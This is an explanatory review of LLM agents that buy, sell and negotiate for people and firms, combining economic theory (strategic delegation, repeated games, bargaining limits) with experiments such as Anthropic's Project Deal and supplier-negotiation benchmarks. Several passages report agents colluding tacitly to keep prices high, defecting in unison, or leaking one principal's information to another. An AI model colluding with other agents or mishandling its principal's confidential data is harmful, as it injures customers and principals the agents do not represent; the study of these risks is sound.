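# AI agents as representatives of people and organisations, and how they behave towards one another

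## AI agents that act for people and organisations

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its actions and adjusting them to what happens. The agents discussed here are LLM agents, which are built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software runs the model in a loop and lets it use tools. People and companies have begun to use these agents to buy, sell, negotiate and schedule for them, and the other party to a deal may be using one too. When many agents interact, the result depends on more than how good each one is. They may find deals that their owners would have missed, fail to make good deals, or keep prices high at everyone else's expense.

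*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as three steps: the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, and observes the result, which feeds into the next plan. The model only produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, turns that text into actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, and turns the outcomes back into text for the model to read. The loop lets a system carry out errands rather than only answer questions. For example, an agent looking for a second-hand bicycle can search the listings, write to a seller, read the reply and move on to another seller, all on one instruction. The harness can also make the agent stop for approval at set points, and the fewer there are, the more independently the agent acts.

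### Acting for someone else

The economist Stephen Ross wrote in 1973 that an agency relationship exists when one party "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for the other". *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) applies this definition to LLM agents. The principal is the party the agent acts for. It can be a consumer, a firm, an online platform or, according to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a group of people. A representative agent is an LLM agent that has its principal's authority to deal with others, and the counterparty is the person, company or agent it deals with.

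People hand a task to an AI agent for much the same reasons they hire a human one. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) list three: the agent's time costs less than the principal's, the agent is better at the job, or the principal would rather not appear in the transaction. They expect cheap agents to replace human go-betweens and also to make it worthwhile to try some tasks that previously weren't worth anyone's time.

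If an agent writes a poor summary of some articles, its user can discard it, but when an agent represents someone, it deals with a counterparty who will act on its messages. The agent usually holds information that its principal would want to keep from the counterparty, above all the worst price the principal would accept. This is a problem for current models, which developers typically train to serve one user in one context. Reid and colleagues warn that these models do not reliably keep one principal's information out of their dealings with another. The agent also makes offers that the counterparty can accept, and it can bind its principal, at least where it has what the law calls actual or apparent authority. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect that lawmakers will have to rethink this limit.

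Even a faithful agent can represent its principal badly if it does not know enough about what the principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues identify two sources of error, which are that people cannot fully spell out what they want and that agents misread what people do spell out. Better models reduce the misreading, but may not help with what people leave out. How much this matters depends on the task. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to know only how to trade one against the other. A buyer may care about light, parks, the number of bedrooms and the age of the building, and may be unaware of some of these preferences.

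The simplest case is a personal assistant with authority to trade, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude interview 69 of its employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they would buy and at what prices. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents spent a week trading on the office messaging system. They posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

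A company can instead hand a single function to an agent, such as procurement, the buying of supplies from other businesses. Shahidi and colleagues count procurement among the markets where comparing sellers takes the most effort. An agent can read every review and compare every attribute, while a human buyer has to take shortcuts. The instruction is fairly narrow (a quantity, a deadline and a price limit), and staff can review the contract before they sign it. The supplier may also use its own sales agent. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly kept their outward-facing agents to simpler work, such as answering customers' queries.

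In the most extreme case, agents do most of a company's work. The startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while people gradually step back, as Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. That is a much broader job than handling a purchase order. If several agents share the work, they must also deal with each other on behalf of the same owner.

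### Bargains, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A few ideas from economics let us judge what went well or badly when agents meet. Suppose the owner of a bicycle would sell it for no less than $40, and a buyer would pay no more than $70. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The surplus, the total gain from the deal, is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, or $30. At a price of $55, each side gains $15. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer $5. As long as there is a deal, the price affects how the surplus is divided but not how large it is.

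Both numbers are private, and each side has reason to keep its own secret. A seller's agent that reveals its $40 minimum can expect an offer of $41. But secrecy can also prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. Suppose the seller's agent can name one final price, the buyer will accept any price up to its limit, and the agent thinks that limit is equally likely to be $50 or $70. Asking $50 brings a certain gain of $10. Asking $70 brings $30 half the time, or $15 on average, so the agent does better to ask $70. If the buyer's limit is really $50, the sale falls through and $10 of surplus is lost, although neither side made a mistake. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that more capable AI may not prevent such failures, because they come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

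An agent's skill can greatly affect how the buyer and seller divide the surplus. Anthropic ran several versions of its office market in parallel, with stronger or weaker models representing the same people. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and for $38 when the weaker one did. The bicycle was sold both times, so the $27 difference changed how the two employees split the surplus but did not reduce the total.

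To predict what several parties will do at once, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no party can gain by changing only its own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched sides alone would be worse off, and so is everyone driving on the right. An equilibrium need not be good for the people in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties, A and B, separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each pair of payoffs below lists A's first.

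| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Repeating the game weakens the incentive to defect, because a party that defects gains 2 points once and then, if the other side defects in response, loses 2 in every later round.

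An LLM agent may be dealing with a near copy of itself, a situation human players seldom face. Some decision theorists, whose work Hammond and colleagues survey, argue that such an agent should cooperate even in a single round, since its copy will probably make the same choice. Similarity does not guarantee cooperation, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

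### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act in compatible ways. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they win or lose together, so two agents competing for one prize don't count. Hammond and colleagues built a small example with two copies of an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions that they took to require pulling over to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each driver was competent by its own rules. Among representative agents, this kind of failure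 is most likely when one principal deploys several of them on a joint task, as in the agent-run company. The agents can often fix it by talking to each other, provided they can tell that they need to.

Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting where at least one party could have done better without another doing worse. This includes wars, lawsuits, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and a bicycle sale that falls through even though the buyer would have paid $10 more than the seller's minimum. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. One diner who does this gains a little convenience, but if every diner's assistant does it, nobody can book a table. No assistant has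 disobeyed its user, so making each agent loyal to its principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' own interests clash.

Collusion is cooperation where others have good reason to want competition. In a market, it means that competitors keep prices above the competitive level, or effort below it, with or without an explicit agreement. The prisoner's dilemma shows why it is tempting. If A and B are two shops, "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting, and the shops do best jointly when both keep the price high. But the table leaves out the customers' payoffs. Suppose each shop can supply a bicycle for $40 and a customer would pay up to $70. Competition pushes the price down towards $40 and leaves most of the $30 surplus with the customer. If the shops' sales agents both hold out for $65, $25 of that surplus goes to the shops, and a second customer,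 who would pay at most $60, goes without a bicycle. Each agent has served its principal well but harmed customers whom neither agent represents.

A general disposition to cooperate is not a safeguard. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents may collude more readily if developers train them to defer to a group, while training them to compete may lead them to try to exploit and dominate other agents.

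Many of these failures are emergent outcomes, results of many interactions that no principal chose and that testing agents one at a time would not reveal. Hammond and colleagues recount how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Neither seller wanted that price, and a test of either program alone would not have produced it. Similarly, software has made it easier to apply for jobs, so each applicant sensibly sends more applications, and Shahidi and colleagues note that many firms now report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Emergent outcomes can also be welcome, as when trades among many strangers produce a price at which supply matches demand.

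### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory derives what parties will do from what they want and the rules they face. Its weak point is that it has to assume what they want. Hadfield and Koh stress that training leaves LLM agents' goals opaque, and that even slight differences between agents and people can grow large in equilibrium.

Simulations use actual models instead of assumed parties. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), LLM agents play both consumer and merchant and bargain without human help, and the more capable agents earn more as sellers and save more as buyers. Researchers can repeat such deals cheaply and vary one thing at a time. But the principals and goods are usually invented, so the deals have no real consequences for anyone. Many simulations also fill a market with copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behaviour than those in its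 own tests, which were all Claude.

Experiments with real people behind the agents partly solve this problem, because the people have their own preferences and can say afterwards whether they are happy with the result. So far, these experiments have been small and run in friendly settings. The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from a single AI company who traded with colleagues, using money that Anthropic had given them.

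Studies of companies run by agents can track how the consequences of decisions build up over weeks or months, which studies of a single negotiation cannot do. But they tend to cover one firm, without a similar human-run firm for comparison, and the operator often has an interest in showing that its own product works, as Skyfall would.

Studies of deployed systems involve real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack, but researchers must infer causes from outside the system. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in local markets with only two stations. The researchers inferred collusion from the margins rather than observing it directly, and the pricing algorithms were much simpler than LLM agents.

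Tests of rules change the institution while keeping the agents the same. Hoshino and colleagues compared free negotiation with central matching, in which participants submit rankings and a fixed procedure pairs them, much as some cities assign pupils to schools. Central matching generally gave more stable and efficient results. However, the agents did not always rank more honestly under a procedure in which participants never gain by lying than under another without that guarantee, and the researchers call matching theory a "useful but incomplete guide". Such tests are limited because the agents have to follow the rule, whereas outside the laboratory a principal who dislikes it can tell the agent to trade elsewhere.

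## What economic theory predicts and why it leaves the outcome open

### Representatives whose aims differ from their principals'

Economists have known since at least 1960 that a principal can sometimes do better with a representative whose aims differ from its own. That year Thomas Schelling, who studied threats and bargaining, pointed out that handing a decision to someone else can make a threat believable. For example, a government that might back down from a fight can make its threat to fight more believable by openly putting an aggressive commander in charge.

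John Vickers applied the idea to companies in 1985. In an example from his *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, firm A is deciding whether to enter a market that firm B has to itself. Entry is profitable only if B does not fight back, and once A is in, B earns more by tolerating it than by fighting. A can therefore ignore threats from an owner who cares about profit. But if A can see that B's managers would fight anyway, it stays out, and B makes more money than it would with managers who cared only about money. Economists use the term strategic delegation for giving a representative aims different from one's own to change how rivals respond.

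*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) examines what happens when every firm can choose the goal its representative pursues. The representatives in the paper are human managers whose pay depends on a formula, but the model applies to any representative that pursues the goal it is given. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The price is 40 minus their combined output (P = 40 − Q), and each unit costs 10 to make. If B makes q units, A's most profitable output is (30 − q)/2, and B's depends on A's output in the same way. When each makes 10 units, neither can earn more by changing only its own output. The price is then 20 and each firm earns a profit of 100.

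Now A's owner tells its representative to maximise a mix of profit and revenue. Revenue ignores costs, so a representative that puts a weight of 0.25 on profit and 0.75 on revenue behaves as if a unit cost 2.50 instead of 10. It will therefore produce more than before, whatever B does. B's representative knows this and cuts back, because its own best output falls as A's rises. A produces 15 units and B 7.5. A's actual profit rises to 112.5, entirely because B cut back.

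B's owner can of course do the same. When both owners choose the best weight against each other, each puts 0.4 on profit.

| Who rewards revenue | Output of A, B | Price | Profit of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10, 10 | 20 | 100, 100 |
| Only A | 15, 7.5 | 17.50 | 112.5, 56.25 |
| Both | 12, 12 | 16 | 72, 72 |

Both owners would prefer the result in the top row, but neither can restore it alone. If A's owner went back to rewarding only profit while B's representative kept its weight of 0.4, A would earn 64 instead of 72. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma even though both representatives follow their instructions perfectly. Customers gain 88 in total from the lower price, while the two firms together lose 56.

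Fershtman and Judd concede that if owners knew demand in advance, they could order their representatives to make 10 units each, and that this would be the more natural outcome to expect. But they argue that owners usually don't know demand in advance and want a representative who can react to what it finds. That is also a reason to use an LLM agent instead of a fixed script. Owners also have less reason to distort their representatives' aims as the number of firms grows. With ten firms and the same demand and costs, the weight on profit is already 0.73. A monopolist has no reason to distort its representative's aims either, because it has no rival to influence.

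### Price competition and hidden instructions

The result reverses if the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. When A raises its price, B's best response is to raise its own a little too, so each owner now wants a representative less aggressive than itself. Suppose each firm sells 30 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's, and a unit again costs 10. If the representatives simply maximise profit, both firms charge 16.67 and each earns 88.9. Under Fershtman and Judd's formulas, the owners instead penalise sales slightly, so that each representative acts as if a unit cost about 10.91. The price rises to 17.27 and each firm's profit to 92.6. Sklivas (1987) also found that strategic delegation moves firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition, which benefits customers, and firms that compete on price closer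 to collusion, which harms them.

All of this requires the rival to know about the instructions. In the example of firms that choose quantities, if A's owner adopts the 0.25 weight in secret, B's representative expects an ordinary profit-seeker and still makes 10 units. A's representative makes 13.75, the price drops to 16.25, and A earns about 86, less than the 100 it started with. Katz (1991) makes the general point in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts do not change the equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that the principal could write a contract that makes the agent act just as the principal would.

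Hiring a delegate can sometimes change the outcome even when the other side cannot see the contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) considers a game where one player offers either $1 or $5 out of $6 and the other accepts or gets nothing. A second player acting for themselves would accept $1, so the first player offers $1. Now suppose the second player pays a delegate to respond, and the first player can see the delegate but not the contract. The first player reasons that nobody would pay for a delegate who would accept $1, so this one must have orders to refuse it. The first player therefore offers $5. This inference is weaker for AI agents. People use them because they are cheap and save time, so the first player can learn little about an agent's orders from its presence.

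Hiring an agent also brings a bargaining advantage only if the principal cannot change its mind later. *Commitments with Third Parties* shows that the advantage disappears if the principal, the agent and the opponent can all keep talking, because they will renegotiate. An LLM agent's instructions usually sit in a private prompt that its owner can rewrite in seconds, so by default it is poor at making commitments. An owner who wants the strategic benefit has to publish the instructions and lock them. There is some evidence that this can work. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) cites an experiment by Erlei in which human experts who cared about their customers out-competed selfish ones by delegating their choices to an LLM agent with a published objective.

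### Cheaper search and bargaining

So far the agents have only shifted money between firms and customers. The hopeful case is that they will also make possible deals that do not happen today. It starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that using a market is costly, because someone has to find out prices, negotiate, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. These costs help explain why firms do some jobs in-house instead of buying them in. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents may soon do the searching, negotiating, contracting and checking for very little money.

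Coase made a related argument in 1960. If bargaining costs nothing and it is clear who has which rights, the parties will agree on the efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. Suppose a bar earns $30 from playing loud music one night, and a quiet night is worth $50 to the person upstairs. If the bar has the right to play, the neighbour can pay it $40 to stop. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, the bar won't pay the $50 or more it would take to buy that right. The night is quiet either way. In practice people don't negotiate with a bar every evening, but AI agents acting for the bar and the neighbour could.

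Shahidi and colleagues add that standard bargaining models assume people want to finish quickly because their time is valuable. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them early, such as by looking in January 2026 for a summer 2027 holiday rental. Agents could also hurt businesses that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose plans that don't fit how much they call. Producers would then have more reason to make what people want rather than what advertising can sell.

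However, price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet made prices easy to compare, even though many economists had expected them to disappear. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices. A buyer who finds a flat that suits them perfectly is less willing to switch to a cheaper one, so the landlord can charge more. Agents that are very good at matching people to products would strengthen this effect. Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to respond with more elaborate ways of hiding the true price.

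### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike human representatives, software can let the other side inspect how it makes decisions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games where each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If the other player submits the same program, both get 3. If the other player submits anything else, the first program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

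The trick is brittle in this form, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their code differs by a comma. It is also hard to carry over to LLM agents. Reading a model's billions of numerical parameters does not reveal what it will do, and a company that shows a counterparty its agent's prompt may be running a different one. Even reliable inspection would help only some of the time. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that it can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. For example, if the buyer's and the seller's agents each lock in a demand for $20 of a $30 surplus before reading the other's code, there is no deal.

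Agents must also choose which agreement to commit to. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, since everyone expects mutual defection otherwise, but hard in the game of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by continuing while the other swerves. A driver who expects the other to swerve will see no benefit in tossing a coin to decide who does.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way around this. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. The paper's version is "safe" because it requires no assumption about how likely each outcome is. The principals jointly change their representatives' instructions so that the representatives face a game with the same strategic structure but better results.

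Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example with payments. In their version of Chicken, B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this, because it always gets more by swerving. But the two sides can sign a binding agreement in advance. Each agent still chooses "dare" or "swerve", but these are now only labels, and the agreement determines what happens next.

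| The agents' choices | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement | How the agreement produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: a 5 in 12 chance that both really dare, otherwise both swerve |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

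Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Halving the payoffs and adding a constant does not change which risks are worth taking, so the agents should make the same choices as before. Whatever they choose, neither side loses by signing, and the two sides can sign without agreeing on who would have backed down.

The argument depends on the agents playing the new game like the old one, which is a reasonable assumption for an ideal player. An LLM agent might instead become bolder when it reads that its loss from a crash is 2 instead of 9, and then the agreement could leave someone worse off. The method also needs commitments that both sides can enforce, and it makes clashes less harmful without preventing them. Finding such improvements can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under some assumptions about how the representatives play, the problem is NP-complete, which means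 that no known method solves every large case quickly. In a variant from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs first compute what they would have done by default and, if that turns out to be wasteful, switch to something better for both sides.

### A limit on bargaining with private information

Coase's 1960 argument assumes that bargaining is free. Even if AI agents make it nearly free, private information can still prevent worthwhile trades, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose that each side's reservation price is private and could lie anywhere in some range, and that the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is possible. Then no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless it forces someone to take part at an expected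 loss or an outsider puts in money.

In the bicycle example from the previous section, the seller would take $40 and the buyer would pay $70. The buyer will admit to $70 if doing so can't raise the price, for instance if the buyer pays whatever minimum the seller reports. The seller will likewise be honest if the seller receives whatever maximum the buyer reports. Under both rules together, though, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $70, so someone else has to supply the missing $30. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer procedure eliminates the shortfall entirely.

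They also calculated how much surplus must be lost. Suppose each reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible procedure without a subsidy completes a sale only when the buyer's price exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals then go through, but they produce 84% of the total possible surplus, because the lost deals are those with the smallest gains.

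This problem is harder to fix than the failed bicycle sale in the previous section, where a deal was always possible and a rule fixing the price at $50 would have saved it. Where the theorem applies, no such rule exists. Smarter agents and unlimited messages make no difference, because the obstacle is each side's incentive to misstate its limit. With many buyers and sellers, however, the loss shrinks quickly, because no single trader's claim moves the price much. It could also help if agents could prove their limits to each other, but a buyer who would pay $70 has no wish to prove it.

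### Many equilibria in one repeated game

Theory is least decisive when the same agents meet repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, both parties might cooperate until one defects, then both defect forever. Whether this strategy can sustain cooperation depends on the discount factor, which is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. The discount factor is lower if the parties are impatient or if there may not be a next round.

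With a discount factor of d, cooperating for ever brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today. Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). The two are equal when d is 0.5. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, so cooperation lasts. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down.

Lasting cooperation is an equilibrium when the discount factor is above 0.5. Lasting defection is an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a party gains nothing by cooperating with someone who will defect regardless. There are many other equilibria. For example, A might always cooperate while B defects in every third round, with both threatening to defect for ever if the other breaks the pattern. A then averages 2 and B about 3.7. This is unfair to A, but A still prefers it to the 1 it would get from lasting defection.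 According to the folk theorem, if the parties are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each party gets more than it could secure on its own (here, 1).

The theorem also covers collusion. If the two firms from the start of this section each cut output to 7.5 units, the price rises to 25 and each earns 112.5. A firm that cheats can earn about 126.6 for one round. If both firms then go back to earning their ordinary 100 each from then on, the cartel holds at any discount factor above about 0.53.

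Economic theory does not settle whether AI agents make cooperation or collusion more likely. Agents that trade every few seconds have little reason to discount the next round, which favours both. But punishing a defector requires recognising it and remembering what it did. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory, or whose counterparties can change their names, is in effect playing a single round every time. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* reports that LLM agents tend to collude without an explicit agreement, but the folk theorem is equally compatible with agents not colluding.

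### Good agents in bad groups

When principals do badly, it matters whether the cause is the individual agents or the way they interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a model for separating the two. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act, but the outcome affects the principals. The paper's example is two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or the coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the coast road 2, but if both choose the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 each on the motorway or 2 each on the coast road.

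Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points each. If one took the coast road instead, it would get 2 and the other would get 6, an average of 4. Suppose the points match exactly what each passenger wants. Then neither car has misunderstood its passenger or made a mistake, yet they average one point less than they could have.

The model scores each kind of failure from 0 to 1:

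| | Each agent | The agents as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to what is best for the group |
| Capability | How much of what it could gain, given what the others do, the agent actually gets | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents close |

The cars score 1 on both individual measures and 0 on group capability. If they split up on half of all days, they would average 3.5 and score 0.5.

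Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four scores are independent, meaning that with any three held fixed, there is a game where the fourth takes any given value. They also prove an upper limit on how much the principals can lose, which is the sum of the contributions from misaligned agents, individual mistakes and poor cooperation. If the agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable as individuals, and their payoffs are on the same scale as their principals', the limit is (1 − group capability) × (best possible average − average in the worst equilibrium). For the cars, this is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which equals their actual loss.

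Principals can lose almost everything even when they control every agent perfectly and the game has only one equilibrium. Small mistakes that do little harm when an agent acts alone can compound in a group until the outcome is close to the worst possible, although in many games they do not. Even agents that are individually perfect and cooperate perfectly may not maximise the principals' total welfare, because they may disagree with the principals about fairness and so weigh the parties against each other differently.

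The researchers also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one score at a time. Alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did, though they attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data. To estimate capability, they had to assume that an observer could watch the agents act both alone and together, which few companies could do with a competitor's agent. The model also leaves out strategic delegation, in which principals take each other into account when choosing their agents. In the duopoly, an owner gains by deliberately misaligning its representative, until the other owner does the same.

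### Why the outcome stays open

Delegation can itself create multiple equilibria, in addition to those the folk theorem describes. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that if everyone knows the representatives' contracts, any outcome that could not be improved for one player without hurting another can become the only equilibrium under the right contracts. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that in a duopoly like the one above, letting owners revise their contracts before these become common knowledge makes maximum joint profit possible. With the numbers used here, that means a price of 25 and a profit of 112.5 each, where the original model predicted a price of 16 and a profit of 72 each for the same product, customers and costs. The parties may settle on one equilibrium out of habit or because their training data made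 it seem normal, and neither can be inferred from the payoffs.

Predictions also depend on details of the market that are hard to observe from outside, such as whether firms compete on quantity or price. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that the outcome is the same in both cases if owners can shape their representatives' incentives freely enough. In a simple market, rewarding a mix of the firm's own profit and its rival's is enough. An LLM agent can take almost any instruction, so owners could give it such incentives. But Fershtman and Judd left them out of their model partly because rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit might be illegal. The prediction then depends on what the law allows and whether anyone enforces it.

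More basically, real players do not always maximise the payoffs specified in the model. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000) had people play the quantity-setting duopoly, with owners choosing between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did, and they were right not to because the managers did not respond as the theory assumes. The evidence is mixed, however. In *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) describe a 2016 experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in which principals did make their agents more aggressive, by paying them less when competitors earned more.

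Small departures from full rationality can reverse a result. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if a rival has to pay even a small cost to observe a commitment, the commitment loses all its value among fully rational players but regains it if the players are slightly less than rational. So to predict whether publishing an agent's instructions will influence its rivals, we would have to know just how rational the rivals' agents are. LLM agents were trained largely on human text and then adjusted in ways that vary between developers, so there is no reason to expect them to behave like either fully rational players or the participants in Huck and colleagues' experiments.

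Agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake at once, a problem that economists rarely had to consider with people. Suppose that 100 buyers each have an agent with a 10% chance of badly overestimating what a used car is worth. If the mistakes are independent, about ten buyers overpay, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 agents run on the same model and see the same misleading advertisement, either none of them overpays or all of them do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but in the second case the market price can jump. The Claude agents in the previous section that all defected at once were a small example. An economic model with a few independent decision-makers doesn't capture this risk.

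Finally, the rules change while the agents interact. Shahidi and colleagues expect that social media platforms may start charging per post if agents flood them, and that shopping sites may shut out agents they do not control. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents for reading their pages. Each such change alters the agents' payoffs, and their behaviour changes in response. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that agents make decisions too fast for people to supervise them live, so guardrails have to be in place beforehand. People will have to write those guardrails without knowing which equilibrium the agents will reach.

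Economic theory is still useful when it doesn't predict a single outcome, because it can rule some outcomes out. In the repeated game, no equilibrium leaves either party with an average payoff below 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result means that a company can't guarantee its bargaining agents will never miss a worthwhile deal between strangers. Theory can also set an upper limit on losses, as Sourbut and colleagues do, and give experimenters a benchmark. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, compares LLM agents' deals with the equilibrium of a bargaining model to distinguish agents that create value from those that hand it to the other side and those that destroy it through delay. Even where theory doesn't give the size of an effect, it often indicates what should change it. If firms' agents compete harder because of their published instructions, then hiding those instructions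 should weaken the effect, which experimenters can test in a laboratory.

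## Simulated negotiations between agents

In a simulated negotiation, researchers write both sides' goals into the agents' prompts, so they know each side's limit. They can then calculate exactly how large the surplus was and how much of it each side got.

### Agents compared with an equilibrium

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests agents on a simplified version of that job. A shop buys a product from a supplier and resells it for $60 a unit. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make, and the two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), and the supplier considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. With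 a discount factor of 0.9, a profit loses 10% of its value each round. Each agent knows both sides' discount factors.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which applies to games where one side knows something the other doesn't. Each side assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, updates them by Bayes' rule after every move, and always chooses the move that is best for it given those probabilities. In this game, a supplier that moves first proposes a contract that only a shop with high demand would accept. If the shop refuses, the supplier can infer that demand is low, and it accepts the shop's smaller counteroffer in round two. If the shop moves first, the supplier can infer demand from the opening offer and accepts at once. Negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average. A deal is always worthwhile in this game, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit does not prevent the two sides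 from capturing the whole surplus.

The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. The models ranged from older, cheaper ones such as GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, which were their makers' flagships around the end of 2025. In the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Other pairings and variations brought the total to 9,840.

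| | Equilibrium | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of surplus captured, ignoring delay | 100% | 95.4% |
| Share of surplus captured, after the cost of delay | 96.4% | 66.2% |

The agents almost always reached a deal, but they took more than twice as long as the equilibrium predicts. One cause was the suppliers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units. That is about halfway between the two levels of demand, which is too few for one kind of shop and too many for the other.

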